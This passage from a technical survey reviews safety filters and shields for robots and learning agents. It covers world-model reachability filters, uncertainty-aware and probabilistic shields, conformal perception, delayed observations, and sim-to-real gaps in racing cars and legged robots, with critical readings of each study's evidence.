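V(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max E[V(*z′*)]},

where ℓ(*z*) is the classifier's score, which is negative for a failure, the maximum runs over the robot's possible actions, and E is the average over the predicted next states *z′*. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does, so the filter takes over before V drops below zero. This method, called reachability analysis, is a continuous version of the backward search that computes a traditional shield. The latent state can contain hundreds of numbers, so a neural network has to approximate V.

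The average in the formula can hide a rare danger. Suppose an action leads to a state with a value of 1 nine times out of ten and to a state with a value of −1 one time out of ten. The average is 0.8, so the action looks safe despite a 10% chance of reaching a state where failure is certain. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter could use the worst of several samples instead.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car, a simulated robot arm among objects that could topple, and a real robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets. For the car, the world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. They report that the filter can learn to identify danger with an F₁ score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms. The score combines both kinds of error, so it does not show how many dangers the filter missed. The filter also reduced safety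 failures by 63.6% compared with a policy learned by imitation, so more than a third remained. The researchers say that even a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and classifier.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model can fail outside its training data. The model was trained on images of a car that had to avoid a circular area and a rectangular one, but none of the images showed the car entering the rectangle. When the model had to predict the result of driving into the rectangle, its predicted images showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would classify driving into the rectangle as safe. Generating more trajectories with the same model would not help, and neither would a perfect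 classifier, because the final predicted image does show a safe state.

Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not reveal the problem either, because the model has replaced an unfamiliar situation with a familiar one. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty of the transition itself:

1. Train several networks to predict the next latent state from the same data, each with a different random starting point.
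2. Measure how much their predictions disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects in the outcome. Disagreement should be greatest where the networks had little data.
3. Use recordings kept out of training to set a threshold that most familiar transitions do not exceed.
4. Treat any transition above the threshold as a failure, and repeat the reachability analysis.

The last step makes the filter steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. Without this step, an alarm might sound only when the robot no longer has a safe way out. Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three tasks that use camera images, including a game of *Jenga* in which a person controlled a real robot arm. They report that the filter detected potential dangers early and reliably proposed safe, familiar actions.

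The filter also blocks harmless actions that are unfamiliar, and the threshold determines how many familiar ones it blocks. If 1% of familiar transitions exceed the threshold, a run of 200 such transitions will produce two false alarms on average. The filter will also block some of the actions that lead to those transitions. With a higher threshold, the filter blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more unfamiliar transitions through.

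The researchers have no labelled examples of unknown dangers, so they set the filter's threshold using familiar transitions alone. The statistical guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a real danger. The guarantee also assumes that the recordings used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as the training data.

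Disagreement between networks is also a poor indicator of rare outcomes of familiar actions. If the recordings contain many "left" moves at cell 2 of the corridor and no slips, all the networks will predict with high confidence that the agent lands in cell 1. The filter allows the move because the situation is familiar, even though the agent could slip into the pit. The networks can agree with equally high confidence when the danger depends on something the camera does not show.

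## Sensor errors, hidden conditions and delays

A shield looks up the allowed actions for the state its sensors report. If that state is wrong, the shield can allow a fatal action even when its model predicts every transition correctly. Suppose every move in the corridor covers one cell, as in the model, so the shield blocks only "left" at cell 1. If a camera reports cell 2 while the agent is in cell 1, the shield allows "left", and the agent falls into the pit. The same thing can happen if the sensors cannot detect the danger or report it too late.

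### Sensor readings as probabilities

Neural networks that interpret camera images usually output probabilities. An ordinary shield needs yes-or-no inputs, so it rounds these probabilities and treats a 40% chance of fire in the next cell as no fire. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probabilities and combine them with logical rules about danger. In their driving example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

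The shield then changes how often the policy chooses each action. If π(*a*) is the original probability of action *a*, the new one is

π⁺(*a*) = π(*a*) · P(safe | *a*) / Σ π(*b*) · P(safe | *b*),

where the sum runs over all actions *b*. If the policy accelerates half the time and otherwise brakes, which is always safe, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%. The risk of a crash falls from 36% to 16%. The shield thus makes dangerous actions rarer but does not rule them out, although a penalty during training also teaches the policy to avoid them.

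Yang and colleagues compared this shield with an ordinary one that used the same sensors and rules. They trained agents on two versions of each of three games, with five runs of 600,000 steps per version. The table shows violations during training, scaled from 0 to 1 separately for each version.

| Task | No shield | Ordinary, perfect sensors | Ordinary, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
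|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Car racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Car racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield did better in five of the six tasks. These results are weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' argument that rounding the sensor values harms safety. The gap between the shields is about as large with perfect sensors, when there is nothing to round, and noise made little difference to the ordinary shield in most tasks. The noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate, so a real test of the method would need less accurate ones.

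Other flaws in the shields explain more of the violations. In car racing, the sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's speed, and with perfect sensors the ordinary shield did worse than no shield. In Pac-Man, extending the probabilistic shield's horizon from one step to three reduced its violations from 0.82 to 0.57, but a four-step calculation took 27 seconds. Ascari and colleagues add that writing future transitions into the shield's rules exactly can be cumbersome.

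The method assumes calibrated sensors: when the network outputs 80% for an obstacle, one should be there in about 80% of cases. If the network outputs 1% for an obstacle that is there, the method calculates that accelerating is 99.1% safe and hardly changes the policy. Yang and colleagues checked their sensor networks on 100 examples. Even 100 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

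### Sets of possible states

A shield can also guard against several possible states at once. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, do this in three steps:

1. Compute a shield as if the agent always knew its state.
2. Use images with known states to calibrate the vision network, so that it outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This technique is called conformal prediction.
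3. Allow an action only if the shield from the first step allows it in every state in the set.

If the network cannot distinguish cell 1 from cell 2, the set contains both and the shield blocks "left". But if an aircraft might be too far to the left or too far to the right of a taxiway, there may be no action that is safe in both cases, and then the agent has no permitted action.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on this taxiing task, with a small simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The network sorted camera images into 15 combinations of position and heading. The new shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that used only the network's top prediction. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures further, but the agent got stuck more often.

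*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures this trade-off in 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. With the setting that minimised failures, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. The setting that maximised completed runs raised the share that finished to 25%, but almost all the other runs failed.

A 95% confidence level for each image gives less assurance over a whole run. If errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 sets omits the true state. An omission does not always lead to a dangerous action, but it leaves the shield's decision without a sound basis.

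The 95% is also an average over the calibration images, and the agent may encounter a different mix. Suppose the sets always contain the true state in easy places but only half the time in hard ones. If 10% of the calibration images come from hard places, the average is 95%. An agent that spends half its time in hard places gets only 75%. Scarbro and colleagues, whose calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, recognise this problem. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent and recalibrating, but leave for future work whether this would restore the guarantee.

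### Tracking the state with uncertain error rates

Scarbro and Mangal partly avoid this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, so the rates don't change when the agent goes to different places. Their shield also uses earlier actions and observations to work out where the agent could be. Because the error rates come from limited data, the shield uses a range for each rate and considers the worst case.

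The numbers from one of their examples fit the corridor. Suppose the probability that the agent is in cell 2, rather than cell 1, is between 40% and 60%. The camera then reports cell 2, which it does 70% to 90% of the time in cell 2 and 20% to 40% of the time in cell 1. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of cell 2 is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and the highest is 87%. A shield that requires 60% confidence blocks "left". A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate 73% and allow it.

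Scarbro and Mangal compared these two kinds of shield on two tasks. The first was the taxiing task, this time with error rates based on real taxiing data. The second was a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produce only three different observations. For each shield, the table shows the results at the setting with the fewest failures.

| Task | Error rates in the shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
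|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | Single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | Ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

These failures are unusually clear evidence that errors about the agent's state can cause harm. The shield and the simulation used the same dynamics, and the underlying shield allows an action only if taking it from the agent's true state is certain to keep the agent safe. So an agent that started safely and knew its state perfectly would never have failed.

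Using ranges reduced failures in both tasks but did not eliminate them, partly because the shield accepts some risk at each step. The strictest setting tested, 95% confidence per step, formally guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe over 20 steps. The shield of Carr and colleagues, which considers every possible state and ignores probabilities, could not find a safe strategy for the taxiing task.

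The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the ranges, but fog or a dirty lens could push them outside. Scarbro and Mangal tested unfavourable rates, but only ones within the ranges, so their results do not show what happens outside them.

### Dangers that the camera does not show

These methods start from a designer's list of states. The world models in the previous section instead learn their own description of the state, which may leave out the danger. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated.

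One version of the filter used colour images, which can show melted wax but not its temperature. Another also used infrared images, which show heat directly. The researchers trained both on 180 recordings of a person controlling the arm and tested each 20 times. With the colour-only filter, the arm failed to lift the pan in 17 trials (85%, 95% confidence interval 61% to 96%). With the infrared filter, it lifted the pan every time. Trials ended after a lift or when the filter's classifier detected a failure, so the 85% measures how often the pan was left on the hotplate, not how often it was confirmed to overheat.

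The colour-only filter often took control before the wax overheated, but then left the pan where it was. A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests why. A vehicle starts on a hot plate, and burns become visible in colour images only after it drives off. A world model trained on these images predicts that the vehicle will be burnt if it leaves but not if it stays. The fallback policy therefore keeps the vehicle on the plate, where it overheats. With infrared images, the policy learns to drive off in time.

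Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. In the simulation, a classifier that used colour images judged whether the vehicle was safe with 86% accuracy. But always answering "safe" would have been right roughly 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues instead estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes:

(H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty before seeing the image *X* and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty afterwards. The result was about 18% for colour images and 91% for infrared.

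The researchers then trained a third filter that received only colour images but had to predict infrared ones too. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so it had learned what to do without an infrared camera on the robot. But its timing was still imprecise. On a scale where 0.75 marks overheating, it took control at 0.52 on average, with wide variation, compared with 0.70 for the filter that had infrared. This approach relies on the link between appearance and heat staying the same after training. On a hotter plate, wax that looks the same could be closer to overheating, and the robot would have no sensor to detect the difference.

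In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice, and filters predicted the risk of a spill. A camera cannot see whether the bottle is full, but a touch sensor in the gripper can provide clues. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills and used conformal prediction to set each filter's risk threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The threshold was 24% for the filter with touch and only 2% for the camera-only filter. With 50 recordings, this method lets about five of the recorded spills through, so the camera-only model had predicted a risk of about 2% or less for those spills.

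With the new thresholds, each filter let the robot spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty, the filter with touch allowed the harmless motion in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only filter in 9. Calibration kept spills near the target for both filters, but the camera-only filter had to block many more safe actions because it had less information. The target is reliable only if future trials resemble the recorded ones. If fuller bottles spill at a smaller tilt, the filter could miss far more than 12% of spills.

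A world model can lose even a visible danger when it compresses an image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters in a task where only the camera reveals an obstacle. The world model's compressed description grouped almost every safe transition with at least one dangerous one. A separate description, learned only from safety labels, did this for fewer than half of the safe transitions. With the filters calibrated to miss the same share of dangers, the one using the separate description blocked about half as many safe actions.

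### Observations that arrive late

A shield can act too late if its observations are delayed, even when they are accurate. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If images arrive 1.5 seconds late and the shield treats them as current, it starts braking when the lorry appears to be 25 metres away. By then the lorry is 10 metres away, and the car hits it at about 7.7 metres per second. A shield that allows for the delay starts braking when the image shows the lorry 40 metres away.

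The shield can calculate the car's own movement during the delay from the commands it has sent, but other road users are harder to predict. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) therefore includes the delay in the game against the environment. In its model, a pedestrian can move one metre in half a second, so after a 1.5-second delay the shield must consider every position within three metres of the last observed one.

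The algorithm first solves the game without a delay, then with a delay of one step, two steps and so on. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before trying longer delays. This keeps the calculation manageable, although in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the delay.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The car had no collisions at an intersection and never violated the specification for pedestrians. The designers had overestimated the car's acceleration and underestimated its braking power, and this safety margin may have helped. In the pedestrian task, the car occasionally entered states where the shield had no safe action, which the researchers attribute to rounding in the model.

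*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which also presents these shields, warns that ignoring delays can cause safety-critical failures. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues did not test a shield that ignores the delay while receiving late observations, so their experiments do not show how many violations the new shields prevent.

Protecting against longer delays reduced a robot's performance in a grid world where it collected treasure while avoiding a child who chased it. As the delay increased from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions in 2,000 steps rose from 91 to 122. These figures are for shields that choose the replacement action expected to leave the robot furthest from danger.

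The guarantee requires a known maximum delay. If designers assume a delay of at most 1.5 seconds but an image arrives after 2 seconds, the car in the earlier example starts braking 20 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. Assuming a larger maximum would prevent this crash, but the shield would intervene earlier on every journey. On a physical robot, the motors also take time to respond, and the assumed maximum has to include that delay.

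## From simulator to physical robot

Motor delay is one of many physical effects that a simulator can omit or get wrong. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between the simulator's behaviour and the physical machine's. Because of this gap, an action that looks safe in the simulator can cause an accident directly. It can also put the machine in a state from which the fallback policy could recover in the simulator but not in reality.

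Friction is the simplest example. Suppose a small car drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. If the friction coefficient between its tyres and the floor is 0.8, it can stop in about 25 centimetres, so a shield might let it continue until the wall is 30 centimetres away. If dust halves the friction, the car needs 51 centimetres. The fallback policy brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

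Other effects also use up the margin. A motor delay of a tenth of a second adds another 20 centimetres. A heavy load lengthens the stopping distance when the brakes, rather than the tyres, limit the braking force. Loose or uneven ground can make a legged robot's foot slip or catch during a recovery step.

Tyre slip affects steering too. The simplest models assume that a car goes where its wheels point, so a car with 33 centimetres between its axles and its front wheels turned by 0.4 radians follows a circle with a radius of 78 centimetres at any speed. At 2 metres per second, this turn requires a sideways acceleration of 5.1 metres per second squared, which is below the 7.8 that tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can provide. At 3 metres per second, it requires 11.5, so the car slides wide. The tightest turn the car can make at that speed has a radius of 1.15 metres.

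### Racing cars and tyre models

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a physical car, one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car, instead of in simulation. The agent learned under a shield they call a supervisor, which still needs a model to predict the car's next position and heading. It uses a single-track model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel. The shield resets variables such as the slip angle to zero before each prediction, so its predictions don't account for a slide that has already begun.

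The researchers computed the safe region with a backward search over a grid of positions and headings, using nine steering angles. If the predicted next state lies outside the region, a simple controller takes over and steers towards the centre of the track. This will usually work, but the search does not prove that it always does, because it ensures only that at least one of the nine angles is safe in the model. The controller calculates its own angle, and the paper describes no check that this angle is safe.

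The agent started with random behaviour and trained for two laps, or about 800 decisions, at a constant 2 metres per second. The shield intervened often at first and rarely by the end, and the car never crashed. Two laps without a crash are weak evidence of safety, since by the zero-failure formula they are compatible with a crash rate of up to 78% per lap. Ignoring slip also probably did little harm at this fixed speed. Evans and colleagues leave speed control and driving at the car's limits to future work.

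The trained agents were tested with the shield removed. On one simulated track, they completed 95% of their laps on average. The remaining crashes are not evidence about the shield's model, because no shield was active.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, used a more detailed model for a 1:28-scale car because tyre forces strongly affect its motion in aggressive manoeuvres. Their model calculates the sideways force on a tyre as

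F = D · sin(C · arctan(B · α)),

where α is the slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the tyre points and the direction in which it moves. B, C and D are constants that describe the tyre. The force grows with the slip angle at first but can never exceed D, so the model car can slide.

Eighty times a second, the filter looks for a sequence of 60 commands that keeps the car on the track for the next 0.75 seconds and brings it to one of a set of states near the centre line. From there, a simple controller should be able to keep the car on the track. The first command must be as close as possible to the one the driver or agent requested.

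Tearle and colleagues tested the filter with a person who deliberately missed corners and swerved towards the wall, and with a neural network that was learning to imitate an expert controller. They report that the filter kept the car within the track boundaries, but they do not give the number of laps, so the experiment provides no failure rate. A motion-capture system tracked the car from outside, which avoided most of the sensor errors that a car with its own cameras would face.

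The filter's theoretical guarantee is weaker on the real car. It covers stretches of track with constant curvature but not the points where the curvature changes, although the researchers found that the car handled these in practice. They also made the track limits "soft", so the filter can plan to cross them but incurs a penalty for doing so. With hard limits, a small disturbance could leave the filter with no solution. The guarantee also assumes that the tyre model is right. If the floor became dusty and D fell, the filter could plan a corner that the tyres could not hold.

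Other researchers have added more of the missing physics to their models. The filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) treats the steering angle and motor torque as part of the car's state and lets commands change them only gradually, so it does not assume that the wheels turn instantly. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which presents another miniature car with a predictive filter, plots simulated and real trajectories on the same track, a simple way to see where the model differs from the real car.

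### A backup policy that gets stuck in tight spaces

No one can compute a grid of safe states for a walking robot with dozens of state variables. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) instead trained a safety critic to predict from camera images how close the robot will come to an obstacle. When the prediction crosses a threshold, a learned backup policy takes over from the policy that pursues the goal. The shield uses no explicit model while the robot moves, but any error in the simulator can still affect it because the critic and the backup policy were both trained there.

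Training began in 500 simulated rooms with random furniture. The second stage, "Lab", was also simulated and used 1,000 rooms with more realistic layouts. The researchers then ran a four-legged Ghost Spirit robot three times in each of ten real rooms.

The robot reached its target in 23 of the 30 trials, collided in four and failed to finish in three. Its collision rate was 13%, compared with about 21% in simulated rooms that it had not seen in training. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the physical robot's rate runs from about 4% to 31%. That interval may be too narrow, because it assumes the trials were independent and groups of three shared a room. These results give no evidence that the move to hardware caused collisions. The robot walked at no more than 1 metre per second, and the researchers had fitted the simulator's dynamics to the real machine.

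For the simulated collisions, Hsu and colleagues point instead to the imperfectly trained backup policy. Tight spaces and complicated images made this policy hard to train. In one example, the shield steered the robot around an obstacle and then away from the target, perhaps because the gap beside the target looked too narrow. This brought the robot close to a wall, and the backup policy could not get it out.

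A larger safety margin did not solve the problem. The critic's values are negative when it predicts that the robot will stay clear of obstacles, so a more negative threshold makes the shield intervene earlier. Moving the threshold from −0.05 to −0.10 raised the success rate in realistic simulated rooms from 67.8% to 78.6%, but moving it to −0.15 lowered it to 76.2%. In one real room, a threshold of −0.10 made the shield keep turning the robot away from the centre, and the robot did not finish any of the three trials. With a threshold of −0.05, it reached the target.

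The researchers also tested an agent without a shield, which avoided collisions in only 13 of 30 real trials. But this agent had learned a different task policy, so the difference between 13 and 26 safe trials does not measure the shield's effect alone.

### Training against a simulated opponent

Designers who do not know exactly how reality will differ from the simulator can train the robot against deliberate disturbances. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a safety policy together with an opponent that pushes the robot with up to 50 newtons of force, in whatever way is most likely to make it fall. The pushes represent both real tugs and errors in the simulator.

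The filter runs a full physics simulation of the robot, with 36 state variables, while the robot walks:

1. Simulate the action that the task policy proposes.
2. Let the safety policy control the simulated robot from then on, while the opponent tries to topple it.
3. Allow the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without any part except its feet touching the ground. Otherwise, use the safety policy.

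The requirement to reach a stable stance protects the robot when the horizon is short. In simulated walking tests, the filter prevented every fall even with a horizon of ten steps, although it intervened more often. A version that only checked for falls within the horizon missed falls that came just after it, and with short horizons it did worse than no filter.

The robot must also be able to maintain the stance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a Unitree Go2 robot jumping across a 25-centimetre gap. With a filter that required it only to reach the far side, the robot was liable to fall on landing or while steadying itself. The paper's filter also requires the robot to remain safe afterwards, and it succeeded much more often.

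Nguyen and colleagues tested their filter on two four-legged robots while people tugged at them, and on irregular terrain not included in training. They compared it with a value-based filter, which relies on a network's estimate of safety instead of simulating the future. The table shows how many runs ended without a fall.

| Test | Gameplay filter | Value-based filter | Task policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
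| Spirit S40, tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Spirit S40, irregular terrain | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Go2, tugs | 8 of 10 | Not tested | 0 of 10 |

The gameplay filter's failures all involved tugs stronger than the 50 newtons used in training. The weakest tug that toppled the S40 peaked at 52.7 newtons, and the Go2 fell only at 104 newtons or more. Because these tugs were stronger than the filter assumed, the falls do not show that its simulation of the robots' legs or motors was wrong.

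The numbers are also too small to rank the filters reliably. If both filters were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 7 against 4 more than a third of the time. People also cannot repeat a tug exactly, and the researchers warn against treating the hardware runs as a precise comparison. The ten terrain runs had no failures, which is encouraging because the filter's simulation did not include that terrain, but this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

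In a much harsher test in simulation, the researchers trained a new opponent to exploit each controller's weaknesses, then played 1,000 games per controller. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in only 3% of games against the opponent trained against it, compared with 84% to 89% under random forces.

The 3% result isolates one kind of model error, a wrong model of the opponent. The filter had checked each action against a weaker opponent than the one the robot then faced. The filter and the test used the same simulated robot, so the sim-to-real gap played no part. Some of the games may have been impossible to win, but the safety policy on its own survived 17% of games against the same opponent from the same starting states, so at least some of the falls were avoidable.

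Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that training finds the worst possible opponent. If it does not, the filter can approve an action that leads to a fall. They advise against relying on such a filter alone in a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

A filter can instead check every disturbance within the allowed range. The *ISAACS poster*, which presents the training method that Nguyen and colleagues extended, reports no violations for such a filter on a simulated car with five state variables. Filters that relied on a single simulated opponent or a learned value failed occasionally. Nguyen and colleagues chose the single opponent because guarding against every disturbance makes a filter much more restrictive.

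Random disturbances are easier to produce than a trained opponent, but training with them protects the robot less well. In hardware tests with tugs from four directions, a policy trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 newtons, while one trained against an opponent withstood at least 100. The researchers explain that random forces rarely produce the worst combination. If the worst case requires each of five quantities to fall within a particular tenth of its range, a random draw finds it about once in 100,000 attempts. *MAGICS* (2024), which improves the training against an opponent, reports that a Go2 stayed upright through a 25-second test with tugs that peaked above 120 newtons.

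### Avoiding obstacles at running speed

Errors in timing and braking matter more at higher speeds. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to run at up to 3.1 metres per second among obstacles. A neural network uses the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles in 11 directions to estimate the risk that it will collide if it keeps following the running policy. If the risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The researchers trained all three components in simulation.

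The researchers tested three trained versions in simulation for 10,000 episodes each, with obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training. With the shield, 5.7% of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 21.7% for the same running policy without it. Using the same policy makes this a fairer comparison than the one in the study by Hsu and colleagues. The share of episodes in which the robot ran out of time rose from 1% without the shield to 15.2% with it.

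On the real robot, the shielded system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute the collision in the corridor to objects that the vision network did not detect in the poor light, which makes it a sensor error rather than an error in the dynamics model. The real sites had different layouts from the simulated courses, so the difference between the real and simulated success rates does not measure the sim-to-real gap.

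That gap showed most clearly when the researchers trained the robot without a form of randomisation meant to cover differences between simulated and real motors. The robot's head then hit the ground as it ran. A shield that detects obstacles cannot prevent such a fall, and a recovery policy that relies on the same motors may fail as well. With the randomisation, the robot crossed icy snow and carried a 12-kilogram load, equal to its own weight. The paper presents these as demonstrations and gives no failure rates.

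The recovery policy also depends on the robot responding quickly. When the shield intervenes, it looks for a new speed and direction that the network rates as safe, and evaluates them as if the robot were already moving that way. The researchers assume that the recovery policy follows these commands closely. But a robot running at 3 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in every tenth of a second before it slows down. If a load or a slippery floor delays the change, the robot could hit an obstacle even though the command was safe.

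The recovery policy can also fail when an obstacle moves faster than the robot can back away. The network learned with stationary obstacles, and the recovery policy trained on backward speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. Suppose a cyclist approaches at 2 metres per second from 1 metre away. Even if the robot immediately backs away at full speed, the cyclist reaches it after two seconds. He, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such collisions may happen and suggest predicting where obstacles will go.

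The shield intervened slightly early to allow for errors in the network. The size of this margin had little effect in simulation, where collision rates stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% as the threshold moved from −0.001 to −0.1. Changing the training signal had a much larger effect. When the signal jumped from "no collision" to "collision" instead of changing gradually, the network failed to detect dangers at the sides of obstacles, and the collision rate rose to 14.7%. Both results come from the simulator in which the network learned, so they concern errors in learning rather than differences between the simulator and the robot.

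### Estimating physical properties during operation

A fixed margin has to cover the slipperiest floor and the heaviest load the robot might encounter, so it is larger than necessary the rest of the time. A shield can instead estimate these properties as the robot moves. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on simulated robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, changing gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes without telling the agent.

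Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

*ŝ′* = *b*₁*g*₁(*s*, *a*) + *b*₂*g*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *b*ₖ*g*ₖ(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the current state and *a* the action. Neural networks learn the functions *g* in advance from 1,000 recorded episodes. During operation, only the weights *b* change, and the method chooses those that best fit the transitions it has just observed. This takes little computation, so the shield can adapt without retraining.

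The shield then gives each candidate action a score,

score = ν(*ŝ′*) − 2*L*Γ,

where ν is a measure of safety such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, *L* limits how quickly that measure can change, and Γ is a bound on the prediction error, based on recent errors. If an action should leave the robot 10 centimetres from an obstacle, *L* is 1 and Γ is 3 centimetres, the score is 4 and the shield allows the action. If recent predictions have been worse and Γ is 6 centimetres, the score is −2 and the shield blocks it. If every candidate has a negative score, the shield picks the highest.

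The theoretical guarantee allows some violations. If predictions stay within the bound 98% of the time, the setting used in the experiments, and the shield always has a safe action to choose, at most 2% of steps are unsafe in the long run, or 20 steps in an episode of 1,000. If the shield lacks a safe action 5% of the time, the limit rises to 6.9%.

Kwon and colleagues trained agents with the hidden properties set between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. They used two types of robot and four tasks, trained each method three times, and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The full method combined the shield with a change to training that steers the policy away from danger. It balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though the researchers gave those methods the true values of the hidden properties.

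This experiment comes closer than the robot studies to isolating the effect of changed physics, because the researchers controlled the changes. But they also added obstacles to the test, so the more crowded course, rather than a wrong friction estimate, could have caused a violation. The six existing methods also used different policies, so the comparison does not show how many violations came from the shield's estimates.

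Online estimation also introduces a delay. Suppose a car estimates the friction coefficient by averaging over its last ten braking steps, nine on a dry floor (0.8) and one on ice (0.2). The estimate is 0.74, so the shield still predicts almost as much braking force as on a dry floor. A car that has not braked recently has no new information about its grip. In the experiments, the hidden properties stayed constant within each episode, which gave the method time to adapt.

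The data used to learn the functions *g* also limit the method. Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield may fail if those data cover extreme conditions poorly, and that users may then trust it too much. They have not yet tried it on a physical robot. Any effect on the robot that the simulator cannot represent, such as a loose joint, would be missing from the data.
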